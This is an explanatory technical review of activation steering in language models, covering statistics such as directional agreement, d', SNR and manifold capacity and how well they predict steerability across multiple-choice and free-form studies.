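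A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that one should expect this result whatever the labels mean. It counts how many of the 2ᵐ ways of dividing m points into two classes a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can achieve. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Let C(m, p) be the number of achievable divisions in p dimensions. Each of them remains achievable when a new point arrives, with the point on one side or the other. If some boundary for that division passes through the new point, a slight shift can put the point on either side, which makes two divisions out of one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(m, p − 1) of the divisions. Hence

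C(m + 1, p) = C(m, p) + C(m, p − 1)

Repeating this step down to a single point gives

C(m, p) = 2 × Σ (m − 1 choose i), summed from i = 0 to p − 1

If there are no more points than dimensions (m ≤ p), the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵐ⁻¹, so all 2ᵐ divisions are achievable. A hyperplane can therefore separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. The theorem requires only that the points are in general position, with no unusual alignments among them. The share of achievable divisions falls to one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which here means 8,192 activations.

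The same recursion shows how little perfect separation of the training examples determines the classification of new ones. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, C(m, p − 1) equals C(m, p), so however the points are divided into two classes, some separating boundary passes through any new point. Other boundaries that fit the training data equally well put the new point on either side. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already noted that a linear classifier needs many training examples before its response to new ones is unambiguous.

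A low effective dimension doesn't remove the problem, because it usually means only that activations vary little in the remaining directions, and slight variation is enough for general position. If the activations instead lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, a hyperplane could achieve practically none of the possible divisions of 1,000 points. LDA magnifies slight variation because it uses the same inverse matrix as whitening, and it has the same weakness. With 1,000 activations in two classes, the result depends on how the software treats the 3,098 or more directions with an estimated variance of zero. This may be why Braun found no significant correlation between d' along the LDA direction and d' on the difference-of-means line, although d' along the logistic direction correlated with both. He attributes the discrepancy to the complex shape of the activation clusters. Measuring d'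 on activations that were not used to fit the classifiers would help decide between the two explanations.

### Inflated d' on training data

The difference-of-means line involves no search for a boundary, but it too comes from the data, and this inflates d' when an experimenter measures it on the same examples. Suppose that the two classes don't differ at all and that each of the p coordinates is independent noise with standard deviation σ. With n examples per class, the difference between the two sample means has a variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate. Its squared length is therefore about 2pσ²/n. The spread of the activations along this random direction is still σ, which gives

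d' ≈ √(2pσ²/n) / σ = √(2p/n)

For 4,096 coordinates and 250 examples per class, d' is 5.7, so only about 0.2 percent of the activations would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, even though the labels are meaningless. The SNR of the same data would be about 1/n, or 0.004, because its denominator includes the noise in all 4,096 coordinates, whereas d' divides by the noise along one line.

A small effective dimension does help here. If the noise varies equally in D directions and not at all in the others, D replaces p in the formula. When the variances are uneven, the participation ratio approximates D. The squares of the true d' and the inflation add, so a true d' of 3 is measured as √(9 + 2D/n) on the training data. On held-out data it is measured as 9 / √(9 + 2D/n), which is too low because the estimated line deviates from the true one.

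| Directions with noise | d' from pure noise, training data | True d' of 3, training data | True d' of 3, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Variation shared within pairs also reduces the inflation, because it cancels in the difference between the means. This multiplies the value for pure noise by √(1 − ρ).

Braun and colleagues also measured d' on the activations that defined the steering vector, but their plots suggest that this inflated d' only moderately. For behaviors that were hard to steer, the two classes overlapped heavily along that vector. Noise spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates would have produced a d' of at least 4 even with 500 examples per class, leaving almost no overlap. Most of the variation must therefore lie in far fewer directions, or the two members of each pair must share most of it. Neither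 may be true in another model, so d' is best measured on held-out pairs. For those pairs, it is also better to drop the absolute value in Braun's definition, because a negative d' would show that the classes have swapped sides.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how far the number of dimensions can be reduced before the classes become difficult to separate. The calculation takes the convex hull of each class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its activations, and projects both hulls onto a random subspace with N dimensions. It then checks whether a hyperplane still separates them. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) defines N_crit as the smallest N for which the projected hulls are separable with a probability of at least one half. The capacity is the number of classes divided by N_crit,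 or 2/N_crit for a positive and a negative class.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the limits of capacity as 2 if each class is a single point and 2/M if each class is a random cloud of M points. With 250 activations per class, a random labeling therefore has a capacity of 0.008 and an N_crit of 250. Cover's theorem gives the same N_crit, because its limit is two points per dimension and the two classes have 500 points in total.

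Because this lower limit depends on the number of examples, Cohen and colleagues compare capacity with its value after shuffling the labels. In an image-recognition network, capacity for the raw pixels matched that of random points, and capacity in the last layers was about ten times as high. The same baseline would make steering datasets of different sizes comparable.

Like d' and SNR, manifold capacity doesn't depend on pairing. Unlike d' on the difference-of-means line, it reflects the shape of the classes in all directions. A separation that exists only in one direction with little variance contributes less than it would to a trained classifier, because most random projections mix that direction with noisier ones. Chou and colleagues break N_crit down into three quantities:

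N_crit = P × dimension / (utility × (1 + 1/radius²))

P is the number of classes. The dimension and radius describe how widely each class spreads, giving more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. Utility is a factor between 0 and 1. Halving the dimension while holding the radius and utility constant halves N_crit and doubles the capacity.

Easier separation isn't always a sign of a better representation. In Chou and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, networks with a lower dimension for the training classes tended to perform worse on new classes, even when their accuracy on the original task was nearly identical. The same pattern held for 20 published network designs, each with two trained versions. The researchers suspect that the lower-dimension networks had specialized too narrowly in their training classes.

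### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move within a set of points without leaving it. *Signatures of Steerability* computes it for the activation differences with the Two-NN estimator, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In a set with many dimensions, most neighbors lie at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the second distance to the first is close to 1. If that ratio is qᵢ for point i, the estimate is

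1 / (average of ln qᵢ)

Ratios averaging about 1.1 correspond to roughly 10 dimensions. A curved surface that bends through many coordinates can still have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but the participation ratio would count those coordinates too.

Intrinsic dimension has a basic weakness as a predictor of steering because it contains no direct information about the common direction of the activation differences. Adding the same vector to every difference leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the intrinsic dimension stays the same. But a long enough vector would raise directional agreement from near 0 to near 1. The two measures may still be related in practice.

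*Signatures of Steerability* tested these statistics on artificial activations, where the true direction is known. Its 300 settings varied the number of coordinates, the number of other features and how much those features overlapped. Across all settings, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of −0.42 with the accuracy of the steering vector. This correlation came from differences between the settings, in particular the number of other features active at once. Within a single setting, where only the gap between the classes and the random seed varied, the median correlation was 0.006 for intrinsic dimension, 0.22 for manifold capacity, and 0.92 for both SNR and directional agreement.

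### When length matters

Directional agreement discards the length of each difference, and SNR divides by the variance, so doubling every activation would change neither. Braun's measurements suggest that little is lost by ignoring how the lengths vary within a dataset. After he divided each length by the dataset's average, the distributions looked alike for easy-to-steer and hard-to-steer behaviors. But the ratio of the average length to the length of the steering vector was near 2 for the most steerable behaviors and above 4 for the least steerable ones. This ratio is the inverse of the length-weighted mean cosine, so it mainly reflects agreement. Ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to cosines of 0.5 and 0.25.

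Steerability also depends on the length of the steering vector, which directional agreement doesn't measure. But length alone isn't a substitute for SNR. *Signatures of Steerability* found that, across persona datasets in its two Llama models, steerability had almost no linear correlation with the vector's squared length but correlated with SNR at 0.65 and 0.70.

The effect of adding a steering vector also depends on the length of the activation. Adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to an activation of length 10 rotates the activation by 11 degrees, but the same vector would rotate an activation of length 40 by only 3 degrees. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether an activation's direction or its length carries the information about a concept. For truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets,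 they trained linear classifiers on the raw activations, on activations scaled to length one and on the lengths alone. Across seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, scaling barely changed the accuracy, while classifiers that used only length performed near chance.

An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva supports measuring directions, but length still affected how well the models wrote. They rotated every activation until its cosine with the steering direction reached a chosen target, then multiplied its length by β. At a target of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity, their measure of damage to fluency, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered task changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

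They suggest that strong rotation at a fixed length shrinks the rest of what the activation represents too much. The geometry is consistent with this. If the activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks its original component to 71 percent, and multiplying its length by a β of 1.2 brings that component back to 86 percent. Plain addition leaves the component intact and makes the whole activation 40 percent longer. In their experiments, addition adjusted to reach the same cosine at every token preserved fluency and general knowledge better than rotation at a fixed length. Length therefore matters most at high steering strengths, and affects side effects more than the target behavior. Activation lengths varied far more in the Gemma model than in the Llama and Qwen models, so adding a fixed vector would rotate Gemma's activations by less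 predictable amounts.

Even angle and length together don't determine how a steering vector will act. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the effect of steering changes as the vector changes slightly in different directions. They call the directions with the strongest curvature sharp. Sharp directions made up only 1 to 5 percent of the squared length of the mean-difference vector. Removing them shortened the vector by less than 3 percent and kept its cosine with the original above 0.974, but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4 and by as much as 12. When they steered along the sharp directions alone, between 53 and 100 percent of inputs moved the wrong way. Removing so small a component would hardly change directional agreement. Finding it requires derivatives of the model's output, which the activation differences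 don't contain.

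## Evidence from multiple-choice tests

Two studies have compared directional agreement with steerability across dozens of behaviors, and both found that behaviors with higher agreement are usually easier to steer. Braun and colleagues tested one older model at a single layer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six newer models at many layers. In both studies, the models chose between two given answers.

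### Thirty-six behaviors in Llama 2

Braun and colleagues chose 36 datasets to match those of Tan and colleagues, and used the same model (Llama 2 7B Chat) and layer (13). For each dataset they computed the steering vector and its directional agreement from 250 contrastive pairs. They then steered the model on 500 other prompts with a multiplier of 1 and recorded how much the propensity changed on each.

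Steering moved about a third of all test inputs the wrong way. The share of these "anti-steerable" inputs ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent, no better than chance, in the worst.

Agreement fell steadily when they ordered the datasets by steerability:

| Steerability rank | Mean directional agreement |
|---|---|
| 1–6 (most steerable) | 0.48 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 |
| 13–18 | 0.34 |
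| 19–24 | 0.29 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 |
| 31–36 (least steerable) | 0.19 |

All these values are well above the 0.06 that 250 random directions would give. But even in the top group, where the cosine is 0.48, a typical activation difference is about 61 degrees away from the steering vector.

Across individual datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the mean steering effect and −0.78 with the anti-steerable share. The discriminability index d', which measures how well positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction, also correlated significantly with both outcomes. The rank correlation between d' and agreement was 0.71.

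A rank correlation of 0.76 allows many exceptions. If agreement and steerability both follow bell curves, then in a random pair of behaviors, the one with higher agreement is also more steerable about 78 percent of the time.

Myopic reward seems to be one of the exceptions. It ranks 32nd of the 36 datasets in steerability. Yet in Braun's table, vectors computed from small subsets of its data have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the full-data vector, the same as for the most steerable dataset. Vectors converge that fast only if the activation differences agree fairly well. Tan and colleagues found that the steering slopes for myopic reward form two separate clusters, so consistent activation differences evidently don't guarantee consistent effects.

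The answer format is a possible confound. The five most steerable datasets all use A or B as answers, while five of the six least steerable use Yes or No. If lettered questions produced both higher agreement and stronger steering, the two would correlate even if agreement were unrelated to the behaviors themselves. Braun's convergence table allows a rough check within each format. The rank correlation between convergence and steerability is about 0.86 among the 21 Yes/No datasets and about 0.57 among the 15 lettered ones. Convergence is only a stand-in for agreement, but the format doesn't seem to explain the whole relationship.

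### Thirty-eight datasets in six newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai used 26 datasets about personality and opinions, five sets of true and false statements, and seven sets of safety questions. Only seven of these datasets are also among Braun's 36, so the results are mostly new evidence. They tested Qwen 3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They computed the steering vector and the statistics from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

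They calculated both Spearman (rank) correlations and Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the six models, with all datasets and layers pooled.

| Statistic | Pearson correlation with steerability | Spearman correlation with steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
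| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

Intrinsic dimension was a weak and inconsistent predictor of how well steering worked. Higher dimension was associated with better steering on the truthfulness and safety datasets, but mostly with worse steering on the personality datasets.

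The personality datasets also help with the problem of answer formats. The model chose between lettered options even when the options were "Yes" and "No", and Bhattarai and Alhanai assigned the letters at random. Within these datasets, the Spearman correlation between agreement and steerability still ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

Pooling the layers mixes comparisons between behaviors with comparisons between layers. Suppose every behavior is easiest to steer in the middle layers, and agreement is also highest there. The pooled correlation would be high even if agreement didn't predict which behaviors are easier to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated partial correlations to separate the two comparisons.

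Their method fits a regression with one indicator variable per layer and correlates what remains. This is equivalent to subtracting each layer's average. If s is the steerability of dataset k at layer l, and x is its agreement, the calculation correlates

s(k, l) − s̄(l) with x(k, l) − x̄(l)

where s̄(l) and x̄(l) are averages over all datasets at that layer. The result shows whether a dataset with above-average agreement for its layer also has above-average steerability for that layer. Someone deciding which behaviors to steer needs this comparison. Subtracting each dataset's average instead compares the layers of one dataset, which helps with choosing where to steer. For the Spearman version, they ranked the values before fitting the regression.

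| Statistic | Comparing datasets, layer held fixed (Pearson / Spearman) | Comparing layers, dataset held fixed (Pearson / Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.07 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.20 |

Agreement therefore distinguishes between behaviors. With the layer held fixed, its Pearson correlation with steerability was 0.68, which corresponds to a little under half of the variance in steerability. In individual models, this correlation ranged from 0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.78 in Gemma 3 4B. Intrinsic dimension had almost no relationship with steerability when the layer was fixed, and its pooled correlation came mainly from differences between layers.

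SNR has a small advantage in the Pearson column, but the rank correlations of SNR and agreement are nearly identical. With the layer held fixed, they differ by at most 0.01 in each of the six models. The formula that links the two measures may explain this. If the members of a pair share about the same proportion of their variation in every dataset, agreement rises whenever SNR does, so both measures rank the datasets in the same order. SNR doesn't depend on how positive and negative examples are paired, so the pairing seems to add little to the prediction here.

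The relationship was also strong near the layers an experimenter would choose for steering. In five of the six models, the correlation between agreement and steerability peaked within four layers of the layer where steering worked best on average. In the sixth, Qwen 3 14B, steering worked best at layer 25 but the correlation peaked at layer 38.

### The confound of vector length

Part of the correlation between agreement and steerability follows from arithmetic, because higher agreement makes the steering vector longer. If the lengths of the differences are unrelated to their cosines with the vector, its length is roughly

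|v| ≈ L × A

where L is the average length of the differences and A is directional agreement. Substituting this into the first-order formula for steerability gives

s ≈ |ḡ| × L × A × cos θ

where ḡ is the mean gradient of the propensity and θ is its angle to the steering vector. Now suppose that agreement reveals nothing about whether the vector points in a useful direction, so that θ is the same for every behavior. Steerability would still rise in proportion to A.

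For example, suppose the differences for two behaviors have an average length of 10, and agreement is 0.48 for one and 0.19 for the other. The steering vectors then have lengths of about 4.8 and 1.9. With both multipliers at 1, the first vector pushes the model about 2.5 times as strongly as the second. Raising the second multiplier to 2.5 would make the two pushes about equal.

Both studies add the plain mean of the differences, so both have this problem. Braun explains that differences that disagree cancel and shorten the vector, and treats this as further support for the role of agreement. But the shorter vector could also explain the weaker effect. The more steerable datasets also tended to have longer individual differences, which adds to the confound.

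Length probably doesn't explain all of the difference in steerability. In Braun and colleagues' standard format, the mean effect was 2.74 for the most steerable datasets and 0.29 for the least steerable, a ratio of more than nine, while agreement differed by a factor of only 2.5. For length to account for the rest, the individual differences would have to be nearly four times as long in the most steerable datasets, but Braun describes their lengths as similar across datasets.

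The anti-steerable share provides a second argument that agreement tracks something besides the vector's length. To first order, the share doesn't depend on length, yet its correlation with agreement is −0.78, slightly stronger than that of the mean effect. The argument doesn't show how much of the 0.76 correlation with effect size would remain if all vectors had the same length. It is also less exact at a multiplier of 1 than at very small multipliers, because curvature in the later layers can reverse some effects.

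Bhattarai and Alhanai report how well the squared length of the steering vector predicts steerability in the personality datasets. Squaring doesn't change the order of the lengths, so the length itself has the same rank correlation with steerability. The next table compares this correlation with that of agreement.

| Model | Length of the steering vector | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.73 |
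| Qwen 3 4B | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Length alone predicted the order almost as well as agreement did in Qwen 3 4B and both Gemma models. Agreement was clearly better only in the Llama models and, to a lesser extent, in Qwen 3 14B. These correlations pool all layers, and vector lengths can vary a lot with depth, so they don't cleanly compare the two predictors at any one layer. A partial correlation with length held fixed would be more informative, but neither study reports one. Using SNR instead of agreement doesn't solve the problem, because it removes scale from the predictor while the measured steerability still depends on the length of the vector.

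A more direct solution is to give all vectors the same length before steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this for seven behaviors in four models. At each layer, it rescales the seven steering vectors to their average length. At the selected settings, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 on held-out questions. Random directions of the same length and vectors built from the same pairs with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so direction matters when length is fixed.

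However, *How Far Can You Steer?* doesn't report how well the activation differences agreed. Its seven behaviors would also be too few for a good test, because a rank correlation from seven points must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level. None of these studies reports the correlation between agreement and steerability for vectors of equal length, although measuring it would require little more than repeating Braun's experiment with rescaled vectors.

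*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that, with plain mean-difference vectors and a fixed multiplier, the steering effect grew steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family. After scaling the added vector to the length of the model's activations, the study found no detectable trend. The study compared models rather than behaviors, but the apparent trend came from the same mistake of treating equal multipliers as equal interventions.

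The vector's length may matter less for outcomes other than the slope in logits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the activation difference with steering quality for 50 behaviors and found practically no relationship. It measured how well the model expressed a trait, which, unlike a slope in logits, needn't rise in proportion to the vector's length.

### Prompt formats that raise agreement

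Braun and colleagues also varied how they wrote the contrastive pairs and found that high agreement doesn't always mean better steering. They built seven formats from different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. For interest in science, for example, the positive instruction told the model to respond as someone who values scientific knowledge, and the negative one as someone who finds it unimportant or boring. In formats without a filled-in answer, they read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. They tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, without instructions or examples.

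Adding instructions made the activation differences much more consistent. In the formats with an instruction and no filled-in answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most datasets. Under the signal-plus-noise model, this requires a directional agreement of about 0.7 or more. In the ordinary format, which has only a filled-in answer, the group averages were between 0.19 and 0.48. If higher agreement led to better control however one obtained it, instructions should have improved steering considerably. The results for all 36 datasets show no such improvement:

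| Elements in the contrastive pairs | Mean effect on propensity | Anti-steerable share |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in answer | 1.30 | 33.2% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% |
| Examples | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Filled-in answer and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% |
| Filled-in answer and examples | 0.63 | 42.9% |
| Instruction and examples | 0.99 | 29.9% |
| All three | 0.58 | 42.8% |

Replacing the filled-in answer with an instruction lowered the anti-steerable share by four percentage points but also reduced the mean effect by almost a third. A second plot in the paper gives somewhat different mean effects, such as 1.52 and 1.20 for the first two rows, but the ordinary format still has the largest.

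The cleanest comparison is between the first and fourth rows, whose formats both include a filled-in answer and differ only in the instruction. In the dataset on average utilitarianism, adding the instruction raised the cosine between subset vectors and the full-data vector from 0.19 to 0.68. Across all datasets, the same change reduced the mean effect from 1.30 to 1.05 and increased the anti-steerable share from 33 to 37 percent.

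The likely reason is that each dataset has one positive and one negative instruction, which appear in every pair. Let b again be the effect of the behavior on the activation, let c be the effect of swapping one instruction for the other, and let eᵢ be the part specific to question i. The activation difference is then

dᵢ = b + c + eᵢ

Averaging reduces eᵢ but not c, which may include the wording, tone or length of the instructions, along with anything else that distinguishes them.

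Suppose that b has length 1, eᵢ has length 3 and all the components are at right angles. With many pairs, adding a constant component of length 6 has these effects:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Cosine between the steering vector and b | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Agreement almost triples while the steering vector turns 81 degrees away from the behavior. Steering may still work about as well as before, because the vector still contains b at its original length. If the later layers barely respond to c, then c only makes the vector longer. If they do respond to it, c can strengthen or weaken the intended effect and also cause side effects.

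The measured angles fit this explanation. The average cosine between the vectors from filled-in answers and those from instructions was 0.16, as in the example. Across all pairs of formats, the average cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors had broadly similar success. There are other possible causes besides the constant component. Braun and colleagues point out that the activations come from different stages in the formats with and without a filled-in answer, and the model may represent different things at those stages. Leaving out the answer also removes the letter component from the differences, which makes them agree more without adding anything irrelevant to the vector.

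Behaviors that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others. For many pairs of formats, the effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents the behavior, and that better training prompts are unlikely to fix it. But the formats agreed much less about individual inputs. The vectors from examples alone correlated negatively with several others, so they tended to work better on inputs where those vectors worked worse. Which inputs fail must therefore depend partly on the vector, and an input that one vector steers the wrong way may respond correctly to another.

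Braun also notes that the test questions resemble the ordinary format more than the others, which may favor the vectors from that format. This could hide some benefit of the instructions. Even so, adding the same pair of contrasting instructions to every example can raise agreement for almost any behavior, so comparing agreement between behaviors is meaningful only if the pairs have the same format.

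### How strong the statistical evidence is

Correlations from a few dozen datasets are imprecise. The rank correlation of 0.76 across Braun's 36 datasets has a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.87. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this interval assumes the datasets are independent and several are closely related. Five concern a model's awareness of what it is, three concern cooperation with copies or other AI systems, and two concern versions of utilitarianism.

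Bhattarai and Alhanai have far more data points because they count each combination of dataset and layer as a separate observation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so 38 datasets give up to 1,216 points. These points are far from independent, since each layer only updates the activation it receives and neighboring layers give similar results. For agreement in this model, Bhattarai and Alhanai report a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.67. If the layers added no independent information, the interval for 38 datasets would be roughly 0.39 to 0.79. The appropriate interval lies between the two and is probably closer to the wider one for comparing behaviors. Resampling whole datasets, with all their layers, would give a better estimate.

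*How Far Can You Steer?* handles a similar problem more carefully. It tests whether the cosine between two behaviors' steering vectors predicts how steering one behavior changes the other. Its 1,176 measurements come from only seven behaviors, so it tests significance by reassigning the behavior labels in all 5,040 possible ways, applying each reassignment to every model and layer. The observed correlation was only 0.29, but no other reassignment produced one as high, so the p-value is about 0.0002, the smallest this test can give. The same procedure would suit the correlation between agreement and steerability, but it would need a random sample of reassignments because 38 datasets can be reassigned in too many ways to try them all.

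The results from the six models aren't independent confirmations, since Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets are steerable in different models. They report a rank correlation of 0.77 between steerability in two models, close to Braun's 0.76 for agreement. Agreement therefore predicts steerability about as well as steering the same behavior in a different model does, but neither study tests whether agreement improves a forecast based on another model.

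Both studies measure steering on questions that they didn't use to build the vector, but neither tests predictions for new behaviors. Such a test would require fitting a formula or choosing a cutoff on some behaviors, then using it to predict the steerability of others. A rank correlation alone can't provide a cutoff, because it depends only on the order of the values. The cutoff might also differ between models or kinds of question.

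Braun, Bhattarai and Alhanai all caution that their results don't establish cause and effect. A clear linear representation of the behavior could produce both consistent activation differences and reliable steering, but so could well-written questions. Low agreement among the activation differences might therefore reflect a poor dataset and not a behavior that is hard to steer. Hundia and colleagues add that the clean relationship between activation geometry and steering success may be partly due to the simplicity of multiple-choice questions.

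## Evidence from free-form text

A multiple-choice test measures the effect of steering using two logits at a single token. A written answer can have hundreds of tokens, each influenced by the ones before it, and the behavior can appear anywhere among them. The experimenter therefore has to decide at which tokens to read the activations for the steering vector. There is no pair of logits to compare, so another language model usually has to judge the result. Strong steering can also ruin the writing, which a forced choice between A and B would not show.

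Directional agreement and d' both tracked steerability across behaviors in multiple-choice tests. Few researchers have checked either one on written answers.

### How judges score steered text

Hundia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For myopic reward, it rated each answer from −5 (focused on the long term) to 5 (focused on the immediate reward). For hallucination, which has no natural opposite, the scale ran from 0 to 5. The judge also rated fluency from 0 to 2.

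The fluency rating matters because a broken answer can still earn points for the steered behavior. Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B toward corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, and asked whether it would accept a change to its writing style. With a multiplier of 2, the model agreed cheerfully. With a multiplier of 10, it agreed and then repeated "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over. The judge gave this broken answer 3 out of 5 for corrigibility but 0 for fluency. Hundia and colleagues therefore kept a combination of layer and multiplier only if at least 29 of its 32 answers scored 1 or more for fluency.

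Fluent answers can also get odd scores. When offered a small reward now or a larger one in a year, the unsteered model replied that it doesn't want rewards. The judge scored this reply −5, as if the model had chosen to wait, though an answer with no clear stance should score 0. Such errors make steering look more effective because they lower the unsteered score.

Some judges give the same text higher scores than others do. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 88,000 responses on a 100-point scale for how strongly the text expressed a concept. The judges' average scores were 59, 48 and 40. Their rankings of the 20 concepts by ease of steering were much more consistent, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.93. A cutoff chosen with one judge may therefore not suit another, even if both rank behaviors similarly.

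*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) adds that a judge may count loosely related words as the concept itself, and recommends listing examples that should not count. Checking automatic labels against human ones also helps. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 600 steered answers. The annotators' agreement with the automatic labels, corrected for chance, was 0.83 out of a possible 1.

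### Too little steering and too much

Fan and colleagues produced 1.4 million steered answers with three small models, 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An answer counted as a success if it included the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. As the multiplier grew, fewer answers lacked the concept but more became incoherent, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all multipliers, it was only 11 to 23 percent, depending on the model and method. This average understates what a well-chosen multiplier can do, because many of those tested were too weak or too strong.

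The best multiplier varied by concept. For some concepts, a small increase in the multiplier took steering from too weak to too strong, while others worked over a wider range. A test with one fixed multiplier can therefore make a behavior look impossible to steer when a different multiplier would work.

The slope used for multiple-choice questions doesn't describe a curve that rises and falls, so studies of written answers often report the best score over several multipliers. This also reduces the effect of vector length, which complicates the multiple-choice correlations, because a larger multiplier can make up for a short steering vector.

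### Choosing a layer with d'

Hundia and colleagues tested whether d' can replace the search for the best layer. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B toward myopic reward, corrigibility, hallucination, survival instinct and sycophancy. The full search covered layers 10 to 31 with multipliers of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. *Predictable Steering*, an earlier version of the work by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, covered only multiple-choice questions and the Gemma model.

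For written answers, each contrastive pair came from the model answering the same question under two opposite system prompts. For example, one prompt told it to always prefer immediate rewards, and the other told it to prefer long-term benefits. Each behavior had 128 pairs for building the vector, and the final test used 32 new prompts.

They compared three places to read the activations:

- averaged over all tokens of the response
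- at the last token of the response
- at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer

For the two response-based methods, they removed the system prompt before reading the activations. When they read activations at the end of the prompt, they had to keep the system prompt because it is the only difference between the two inputs at that point.

To evaluate d', they calculated how much of the best possible improvement it recovered:

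share recovered = (score at chosen layer − unsteered score) / (score at best layer − unsteered score)

In multiple choice, for example, steering at the layer with the highest d' raised Gemma's hallucination rate from 0.32 to 0.72. Steering at the best layer raised it to 0.96, so the highest-d' layer recovered 0.40/0.64, or 63 percent, of the best layer's increase. The table gives medians over the 15 combinations of model and behavior. The "best of three" column uses whichever of the three layers with the highest d' did best on the validation prompts.

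| Where the activations come from | Layer with the highest d' | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written answer, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Written answer, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Written answer, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Trying three layers takes 15 steered runs instead of the 110 in the full search, and with averaged activations it usually finds equally strong steering. The largest loss was for survival instinct in Llama, where the best of the three layers reached 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the full search found 0.76. Vectors from the last response token steered less well overall, and d' predicted their best layer poorly. In Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest d' did not increase hallucination.

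Hundia and colleagues compare d' only with the full search, and not with a simpler rule such as always trying three layers between 11 and 18. Nearly all the best layers for Llama and Qwen in the multiple-choice tests lay in that range, so the simpler rule might also do well. It is therefore unclear how much of the recovered improvement is due to d'.

Even so, d' has an advantage over the measure in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. That measure depends on how well the model's output step can decode a known target token, and Hundia and colleagues point out that sycophancy has no such token.

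### Reading success from a single answer

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an activation's coordinate t along the difference-of-means line can show if steering worked on a single input. They generated an answer with steering, then ran the finished text through the model again without steering. If the resulting activation had t > 0, they predicted that the answer showed the behavior. They scored these predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance.

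In multiple choice, the coefficient was at least 0.92, wherever it could be calculated, for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination, whose highest d' was between 5 and 10. It ranged from −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose highest d' was between 1.7 and 2.5.

The experimenter measures t after the model has answered, so this isn't a forecast. In multiple choice, the activation comes from the chosen letter, so a high coefficient mainly shows that the model represents which option that letter stands for. Measuring t could still make it unnecessary to run a judge.

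The method mostly failed on written answers. Many coefficients were within 0.36 of zero, roughly the range expected by chance with about 30 answers. In most cases where the method appeared to work, every steered answer showed the behavior, so these cases couldn't show whether t separates successes from failures.

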